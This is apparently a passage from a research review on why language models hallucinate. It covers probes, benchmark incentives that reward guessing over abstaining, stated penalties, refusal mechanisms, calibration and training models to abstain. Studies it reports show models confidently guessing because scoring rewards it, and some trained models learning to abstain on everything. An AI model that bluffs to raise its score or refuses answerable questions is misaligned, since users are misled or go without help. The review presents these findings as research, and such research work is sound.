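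A probe could also be measuring how hard the question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) by predicting whether a model would answer correctly from the hidden states of a different model that had read the same question. These predictions were about as good as those from the model's own hidden states, probably because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Where the models differed, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none in mathematics. Most of what such probes detect before an answer can therefore be found in other models too, though a small part is specific to the model.

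If wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe can also do well just by measuring length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to predict whether that word was accurate. They gave each word to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone could help a probe.

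The control is incomplete because a flexible probe can combine the two cues. If short answers are usually right, the probe can learn that "True" tends to be accurate after a short answer and "False" after a long one. A linear probe can't combine the cues unless the hidden state already does, so the linear results are safer evidence. In three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the best linear probes scored 0.61 to 0.71 on unseen questions from TriviaQA, the dataset they were trained on. They scored 0.63 to 0.70 on a second dataset and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA, which tests long-tail facts. Shuffling the labels 1,000 times never produced scores as high. A real signal seems to remain, but the scores are much lower than the 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues reported for a larger model.

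Bhandari and colleagues' more flexible probes beat ordinary probes in five of six tests on new datasets. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probes did better in two of the three models. This suggests that ordinary probes partly learn quirks of their training set, although the difference could also arise because the two kinds read different tokens.

Researchers still disagree about whether there is a general truth signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes earlier probes that failed when statements contained a "not", and proposes that there are both general and topic-specific signals. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight linear probes that differed mainly in their training data, and found that one trained on plain factual statements could struggle in conversations. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) initially reported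 that hidden states were far better than output probabilities at picking right answers. The paper is now listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so that reported advantage is best treated as doubtful.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the signal is absent. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe can't learn to separate truth from the answer the prompt calls for if the two always coincide in the probe's training data. It may then fail on new prompts even though another linear probe could read the truth from the same hidden states.

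## The case that the model guesses when it should say it does not know

A model that lacks a fact, or can't recall it, could say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argued in a September 2025 preprint, and again in *Nature* in April 2026, that models often answer anyway because their training and testing reward it. They say that pretraining makes some false statements likely, and that most of the tests developers use to compare models give a guess a better score than saying "I don't know".

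### Telling valid statements from errors

A language model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only repeats an error-free text. A proof that pretraining causes errors therefore has to use the fact that pretraining fits a model to the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues do this by turning the model into a classifier that labels statements as valid or invalid.

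Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The classifier faces a test in which half the statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random. It labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the training text contains no errors, then:

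Error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates an error. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test, so each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of it. The classifier wrongly accepts an error when the model gives it a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, which means the model generates that error more than twice as often as it appears in the test. If the classifier instead rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the missing probability must have gone to other statements below the cut-off, nearly all of which are errors.

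The bound can be close to the actual error rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a text states the birthdays of 100 people equally often. A model has learned 80 of them, and for each of the other 20 people it spreads the probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 100 true birthday statements and 36,400 false ones, so the cut-off is 1/36,400. Each date for an unlearned birthday has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the cut-off. The classifier therefore rejects 20 of the 100 true statements and makes no other mistakes, for a misclassification rate of 10 percent. The model is perfectly calibrated in this sense (δ = 0), so by the theorem at least 19.7 percent of its statements are false, and the actual figure is 19.9 percent.

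Suppose a second model states only the 80 birthdays it has learned. It makes no errors, but those statements make up 100 percent of its output and only 80 percent of the training distribution. Its δ is therefore 0.2, which cancels the bound. Abstaining on the other 20 people would have the same effect.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model generated the statements above the cut-off too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor would lower its loss, and training should produce such a simple improvement. A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it. The proof applies to any method that fits a model to a distribution of text, including methods that don't predict one token at a time.

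A high misclassification rate can have several causes. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, which leads to the singleton bound that Kalai and Vempala proved earlier. Other errors come from a model poorly suited to the task. Older models predicted each word from only the previous two, so they had no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of" when the earlier "she" or "he" was further back. If "she" and "he" are equally common and only the matching pronoun counts as valid, such a model must be wrong at least half the time. Newer models have trouble counting letters because they read tokens. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three.

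The theorem holds regardless of why valid statements are hard to recognise, so it isn't evidence for missing knowledge over failed recall. It also applies only to pretrained models. The second half of the argument covers why post-training often fails to teach them to abstain.

### Why a guess outscores an admission

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer earns p points on average. Even guessing a person's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so a model that never abstains can expect the highest score.

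Kalai and colleagues imagine two models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure, and it gets the higher score. They compare Model B with a student who bluffs on an exam, and point out that people also learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. WildBench's graders score responses to real user requests out of 10. An "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4 because it fails to help, while a fair response containing hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

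Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues ran each model with the plain question and then with an instruction never to abstain:

| SimpleQA result (%) | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | o4-mini, told never to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

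On the plain questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

The table also shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. The instruction made it answer a further 61.7 percent of the questions, but it got only about 9 percent of these right, which added 5.8 points to its share of right answers. Without the instruction, 43 percent of its answers had been right. The model evidently had some usable measure of its own reliability, and o4-mini's near-total failure to abstain may be due more to its training than to its knowledge.

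These results establish the incentive, but not how strongly developers respond to it. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores influence the choice of data, methods and models throughout development. This is plausible, but they did not test it. AA-Omniscience already penalises wrong answers, yet leading models in late 2026 still differ widely in how often they guess on it.

### Stating the penalty in the question

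The alternative score that Wei and colleagues describe for SimpleQA subtracts a fixed penalty, here called L, for each wrong answer. The threshold for guessing follows from the expected score of an answer with probability p of being right:

p − (1 − p)L

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p is above the threshold t = L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50 percent for L = 1, 75 percent for L = 3 and 90 percent for L = 9.

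| Probability that the answer is right | Expected score at L = 1 | At L = 3 | At L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The model that gives the invented Ostrey bridge's opening year a probability of 0.40 should therefore abstain at all three penalties. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.80 should answer at the first two and abstain at the third.

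Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but graders have usually applied them without telling the model. The prompt then gives no indication of whether a wrong answer loses one point or nine. The right penalty depends on the situation, since making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the load limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule alongside the question. They mostly used an equivalent version in which an abstention earns t points and a wrong answer earns 0. For a penalty of L = 3, they wrote in the prompt that abstaining earns 75 percent of the credit.

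A February 2026 test of the idea used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives the average score without and with this check.

| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
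|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors but lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining was pointless at zero, so the improvement there came from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

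Stating the rule without the check also helped. At L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

The models still abstained far too rarely, even though they had been told the penalty for an error. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so a program that refused every question would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75 percent of a model's answers were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90 percent at L = 9.

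Smaller models seem to respond to the wording more than to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75 percent, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91 percent. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points.

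Without the line, the higher threshold made the models abstain 5.5 points less often. The models made inconsistent decisions on up to 40 percent of the questions, depending on the model, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. Moon also gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was right, so they did not have to estimate it themselves, but the threshold still barely affected their decisions. A high abstention rate under a stated penalty is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the penalty to decide whether to answer.

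Results for larger models are mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models largely ignored penalties stated in the prompt, whereas Kalai and colleagues found a partial response. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B used its own confidence to decide whether to answer. When the prompt gave no confidence threshold, the model was more likely to abstain than to answer if its confidence was below about 39 percent. The model gave its confidence only about two-thirds as much weight as it should have, relative to the threshold, when the prompt stated one.

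### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Researchers have found parts of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers or abstains. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this mechanism with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks each of the model's hidden states into a few features from a very large set. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise.

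The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, they found some features that were active almost only on known names and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. One feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

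To test whether the features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time. Removing the model's ability to produce that feature made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature.

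The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, so post-training seems to have connected refusals to a signal that pretraining had already produced. The unknown-name feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, and facts normally reach the answer through that attention. However, the changes were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

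Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, in which refusal appears to be the default. Features that promote a response such as "I can't answer" become active for almost any question in a chat, but features for familiar names and topics suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the refusal and the model answers "basketball". When a user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the refusal and the model apologises. If researchers artificially activate the familiarity features, the model names a sport at random.

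This arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiarity features, and when researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by him.

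The Karpathy error is a guess in the ordinary sense, since the model produced something plausible for a deep-learning researcher. It also resembles the "associated" errors that Cheang and colleagues found, in which internal activity looks much like successful recall. But the case doesn't show whether the model had stored any of Karpathy's papers. A signal that a name is familiar can't show whether a fact is missing or is stored but wasn't recalled for that question, and it gives little evidence about whether any particular fact is right.

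### Calibration before and after post-training

If pretraining produces calibrated models, a good measure of uncertainty should be available before post-training begins. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested this for whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled many responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

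In tests of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were pretrained models that reasoned step by step before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by extending the argument about loss. If a model were 70 percent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 percent, it could lower its loss by giving its most probable answers less probability. To do so, it must be able to predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts to write. That is possible for a one-word answer but much harder when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet produced. The explanation also suggests that post-training breaks calibration because its objectives no longer reward matching probabilities to frequencies. Part of the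 theory has been proved, and the rest is a conjecture that the experiments support.

Training a model on people's preferences can make its confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Moon compared open models after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, and found that the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by 9.3 points. But Moon also cites a 2022 study in which models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature. If that single adjustment can correct the probabilities, the model still ranks its answers in a useful order and has mostly become too confident in all of them.

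### Training models to abstain

The incentive argument predicts that rewarding only right answers will remove abstention, and researchers can test that directly with reinforcement learning. One common method samples a group of responses to each question and raises the probability of those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose a group of four contains one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention:

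| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | Difference from average | Three-way reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward discourages the abstention exactly as much as the falsehoods, while training with the three-way reward encourages the abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) found, as predicted, that the right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero and the three-way reward preserved it. This is the best evidence that guessing can come from the reward rather than from what a model knows. The right-or-wrong reward also improved recall in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so using it to improve recall can make a model abstain less.

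The three-way reward can also teach a model to abstain too often. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always score above the group's average. Such groups are common when the questions are hard. *KARL* (2026) found that a model can then learn to abstain on everything. Once every response in a group is an abstention, they all earn the same reward, so the group provides no training signal.

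Several groups have tried to adjust the reward to what the model can answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, set the reward for abstaining according to how much a model's sampled responses agreed. This beat a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, though it did not lower accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

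Training one model to adapt to whatever penalty the user states has been harder. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained separate models with different penalties and got cautious and bold versions, which did better than a single model trained on varying penalties. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model with Kalai and colleagues' rule in the prompt and a random threshold each time. The model hallucinated less overall but did not adapt to the threshold. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on stated thresholds, but the training did not carry over consistently to thresholds the model hadn't seen. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a training method to solve this problem and reports fine control over the confidence target.

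An alternative is to have a separate program decide whether to show the model's answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), reinforcement learning gave inconclusive results, but a trained selector that chose which answers to show raised the average score, answered more questions and made fewer errors. The paper gives one reason reinforcement learning struggled. If every response in a group is an answer, a fixed penalty for answering lowers all their rewards equally, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels the penalty. A model that never abstains may therefore get no signal that it should. The experiments covered only one family of models, so the selector's advantage may not hold for others.

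### Confident errors and the cost of abstaining

A confidence threshold helps only if a model is less confident when it is wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model made confidently even though it knew the fact. They collected errors in the same way as Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), but added a prompt in which a child asks for help with a school project. They measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and how well sampled answers agreed in meaning.

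In between 10 and 40 percent of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In the pretrained version of Mistral 7B, about 20 percent of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20 percent had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was no better than the 9-billion-parameter version.

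These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. Of the confident errors Llama 3.1 8B made on trivia questions with at least one of two prompts, 27 percent appeared with both, compared with under 4 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. One prompt, the earlier study's story about a weak student, encouraged guessing, but the other, the child's request, did not. A rule about when to guess would not catch these errors, because the models gave the wrong answers so confidently.

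Even when a model's confidence is informative, refusing to answer when confidence is low discards some right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is 60 percent confident in every answer and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to tell which answers are wrong. With a stated penalty of L = 3, it should refuse every question, including the 60 percent it would have got right.

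For a more realistic estimate, they simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25 percent of questions wrong. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71 (0.5 is chance). Reducing the error rate to 5 percent meant withholding 52 percent of its right answers. At an AUC of 0.85, the share withheld was still about 28 percent, and it fell below 5 percent only at an AUC of 0.95 or more. The studies they reviewed mostly reported AUCs from 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

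By choosing when to abstain rather than answering almost everything, GPT-5-mini gave about 27 percent fewer right answers and about 73 percent fewer wrong ones. Many users would accept that trade. But most of the answers it still gave were wrong, so better incentives alone would not have made it reliable on those questions.

Yona and colleagues conclude that most progress on factual questions has come from giving models more knowledge, and that making models more aware of what they know may be fundamentally hard. The second claim is a conjecture based partly on probes failing to work across datasets, and better methods could still find signals that current ones miss. Their objection to relying on incentives is stronger, because a penalty can change how a model uses its confidence but can't by itself make that confidence more informative.

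Yona and colleagues suggest a third option besides answering and abstaining, which is to answer in wording that matches the model's own uncertainty. A model that would often give a different year if asked again might say that the Ostrey bridge "probably" opened in 1887. Users still get the right answers, along with a warning about the others. This also lowers the hallucination count partly by definition, since they count only confident errors as hallucinations.

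Such hedging is hard to teach with fixed examples. An "I don't know" example trains the wrong behaviour if the model can answer the question, and what a model can answer changes during training. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, regardless of how uncertain it is. It would then hedge about Josh Batson's papers but still confidently attribute the wrong paper to Andrej Karpathy.

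## Recalling an answer versus working one out

A model asked whether a robin can fly can recall the answer, because many sentences in its training text describe robins flying. If it is told that an invented animal called a wug is a robin, and is then asked whether a wug can fly, it has to infer the answer. The inference may go wrong, or a memorised association may override it. Researchers have found both kinds of error, and the thinking that modern models do before answering can correct or cause either kind.

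### Invented animals

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 models on pairs of sentences. In the simplest pair, a model passed if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after "a robin" than after "a penguin". In a harder pair, one sentence was preceded by a statement that a wug was a robin, and the other by a statement that a wug was a penguin. In the hardest, the text stated that a wug was a robin and a dax was a penguin, and the model had to give "can fly" a higher probability after "a wug" than after "a dax". Both sentences in this pair come after mentions of robins and penguins, so associating "robin" with "fly" is not enough to choose the right one.

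| Test | Average accuracy (%), where chance is 50 |
|---|---|
| Known animals | 67.1 |
| One invented animal | 68.9 |
| Two invented animals, with the misleading one described first | 59.2 |
| Two invented animals, with the misleading one described last | 47.2 |

The models seemed to do as well with one invented animal as with known ones. Some of their success can't have come from applying a fact they had, because they passed 41.3 percent of the invented-animal pairs whose known-animal version they had failed.

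When the text described two invented animals, models that write from left to right tended to assign the property to the one described last. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scored 26.2 points below chance here, even on pairs where it had the right fact about the known animals. Every version of GPT-3 also scored below chance on a smaller sample. As with the random words in NumerSense, the wording around the answer affected the results more than the animal did.

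These models are obsolete. Misra and colleagues gave them no worked examples, which might have helped, and did not test people on the same sentences.

### Conclusions that sound familiar

A model can also misjudge an inference because the conclusion is already familiar. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) asked models whether a conclusion followed from a premise. For example, the premise that George Bush was governor of Texas implies that he is a politician from Texas. The researchers then replaced the premise with a random one about the same names, such as that Bush resided in Texas. The conclusion is still true, but it no longer follows from the premise.

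They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. When LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B had called a conclusion true, they were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to say wrongly that it followed from a random premise as when they had not. About a tenth of the random premises did happen to support the conclusion, so some answers counted as errors were correct. But there is no obvious reason why this would happen much more often with familiar conclusions.

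In a second experiment, McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in each inference without changing its logic. For example, "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the inference remains valid when Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3 percent of valid inferences with the original names, 66.5 percent with rarely mentioned names and 55.3 percent with frequently mentioned ones. The models apparently used the names to look up a remembered statement. LLaMA and PaLM showed the same pattern without any post-training, so it must have come from pretraining.

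A newer model shows a smaller gap between real and fictitious entities. *MemoReason* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on reasoning questions about both. With low thinking effort, it correctly answered 90.8 percent of questions about real entities and 87.7 percent of those about fictitious ones. Medium effort raised the scores to 94.3 and 89.9 percent, and high effort lowered both slightly. The gap remained at every setting. The test differs from the one in 2023, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable, but this model could answer most reasoning questions about entities it had never read about.

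### Known facts that go unused

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests memory against inference with 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists, plus a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a question might describe a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and give Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the candidates. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because his name is closely associated with relativity.

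The researchers also asked two direct questions about the deciding fact, one for each candidate. The table shows how often models chose the wrong scientist when they were given only the two names and the description. In each pair of figures, the first is for low thinking effort and the second for high. For DeepSeek, the first is for a version that does not think and the second for one that does.

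| Model | All questions (% wrong) | Questions where the model knew both facts (% wrong) | Errors made despite knowing both facts (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 → 6.2 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 60.7 → 36.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 → 10.6 | 34.5 → 6.0 | 55.1 → 45.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 → 3.1 | 2.0 → 2.6 | 78.1 → 80.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 → 10.3 | 7.9 → 6.2 | 57.6 → 53.0 |

In most rows, more than half the errors occurred even though the model had answered both direct questions correctly. The model got both wrong in at most 5.5 percent of errors. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these mistakes. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with those of other models because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

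Hu and colleagues argue that a common association won out over the inference. They derive a rough lower limit on how strongly a model favours the wrong answer:

P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ (f_wrong / f_right) × (c_wrong / c_right)

Here f is how often the association behind each answer appears in the training text, and c is how strongly that association leads to its answer. If the wrong association is 20 times as common and the c values are equal, the wrong answer is at least about 20 times as likely. But the derivation assumes that the description does not change the balance between the two answers, which is close to assuming that the model does not use the deciding fact.

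The researchers could not measure f in these models' training text, so they used each scientist's fame as a rough check. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous. They conclude that the misleading associations must be more specific, such as a link between a person and an award. That is possible, but they have not tested it directly.

Failed recall explains the results at least as well. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst got only 3.4 percent wrong. The models could evidently make the comparison when given the facts, but they often failed to recall the deciding fact from their weights when the question did not ask for it directly.

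That explanation doesn't cover a second set of 500 everyday questions, whose prompts contained the deciding constraint. One example of the problem is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Gemini got 3.6 percent of the 500 questions wrong, GPT 8.8 percent, Claude 16.2 percent and DeepSeek's chat model 36.4 percent. Here a familiar pattern, that people walk short distances, does seem to override an inference that needs no obscure facts.

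### Counting the legs in an altered picture

Pictures offer a direct test of whether a model recalls an answer or works it out, because the right answer is visible. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image editor to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, giving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models got 100 percent right on the unaltered pictures they were shown but averaged 2.12 percent on the altered ones, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got none right.

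The models also did badly on altered logos, flags and game boards. Across all seven subjects, they got 17.05 percent right, and 75.7 percent of their answers matched the familiar but wrong answer that the researchers had predicted. A model that miscounts five legs as four would also match the prediction, so this figure alone doesn't prove that memory caused the errors.

Other tests make memory a more likely cause. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14 percent and more than halved the share of familiar wrong answers. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" on a shoe with an extra stripe, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. A linear probe counted legs with 95.26 percent accuracy using the output of the vision encoder, the first stage of a model, which turns a picture into numbers. The researchers presumably ran the probe on open models, since the five they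 tested are closed, but the result suggests that the encoder can preserve information about the extra leg.

Among thinking models, accuracy rose to about 40 percent as thinking got longer, then fell. This correlation doesn't show that the length of thinking caused the change, because a model may think longest about the pictures that are hardest for it. Asking the models to double-check barely helped.

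The 2 percent figure is from models released in early 2025, though Vo and colleagues found similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok 4. Today's top models would probably do much better, judging by their scores on Humanity's First Exam, but some models tested on it still answered an altered puzzle as if it were the familiar version.

### Why thinking helps with one-step facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues asked why thinking helps even with questions that take only one step. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose thinking can be switched on or off, so the weights were the same in both conditions.

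For each question they sampled up to 100 answers, then measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Thinking raised this share for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. So thinking led to right answers on some questions where sampling without it had produced none, rather than only making common right answers more common. Thinking did not help noticeably more with questions labelled as complex, although there were too few of those for a precise comparison.

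One possible reason is that extra tokens allow extra computation. Each token adds hidden states that later tokens can use, even if its meaning is irrelevant. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy on a single try (%) | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
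| Repeated filler in place of thinking | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |

Filler therefore accounted for most of the gain on a single try. Some of that could have come from switching the thinking mode on, so the researchers also tested the phrase written only once. Repeating it did consistently better, which suggests that the extra computation helped. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Over many tries, filler never matched real thinking.

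The content of the thinking must therefore matter too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts the model had written, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking switched off. The model did much better with these facts than with filler of similar length. When this list replaced the model's thinking on EntityQuestions, the model did as well as with full thinking.

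For example, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning first. When given a list of the first nine kings that it had recalled, it correctly named Birendra. When given filler text, it named the seventh king. The researchers call this priming, in which related facts make the answer easier to recall. But naming the king who follows the ninth is also close to working the answer out, so recall and inference are hard to separate here. The filtering also left in mentions of the answer that did not link it to the question, and these may have served as hints.

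The facts a model recalls while thinking can be false. Researchers used a Gemini model with web search to check every fact in the thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts still tended to do worse, but the difference was much smaller. The researchers based this finding on a fitted line with a slope below 1. Random variation can also produce such a slope, since some of the rates came from as few as ten attempts. The evidence that false facts cause wrong answers is therefore weaker than the overall gap suggests.

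Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. A system that can check these facts on the web could usually look up the answer instead, so the result is more useful for training, where developers could reward a model for recalling true facts as it works out an answer.

### Errors that grow from a false start

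A false statement can affect everything the model writes after it. Zhang, Press and colleagues studied this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), using ChatGPT and GPT-4, which by default did not think before answering. They asked 500 yes-or-no questions in each of three areas: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities.

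Both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95 percent of the time. A network can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces a token, and these questions need several steps, so the first word was often wrong, and the models then justified the wrong answer. GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9677 was not prime and claimed that it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9685.

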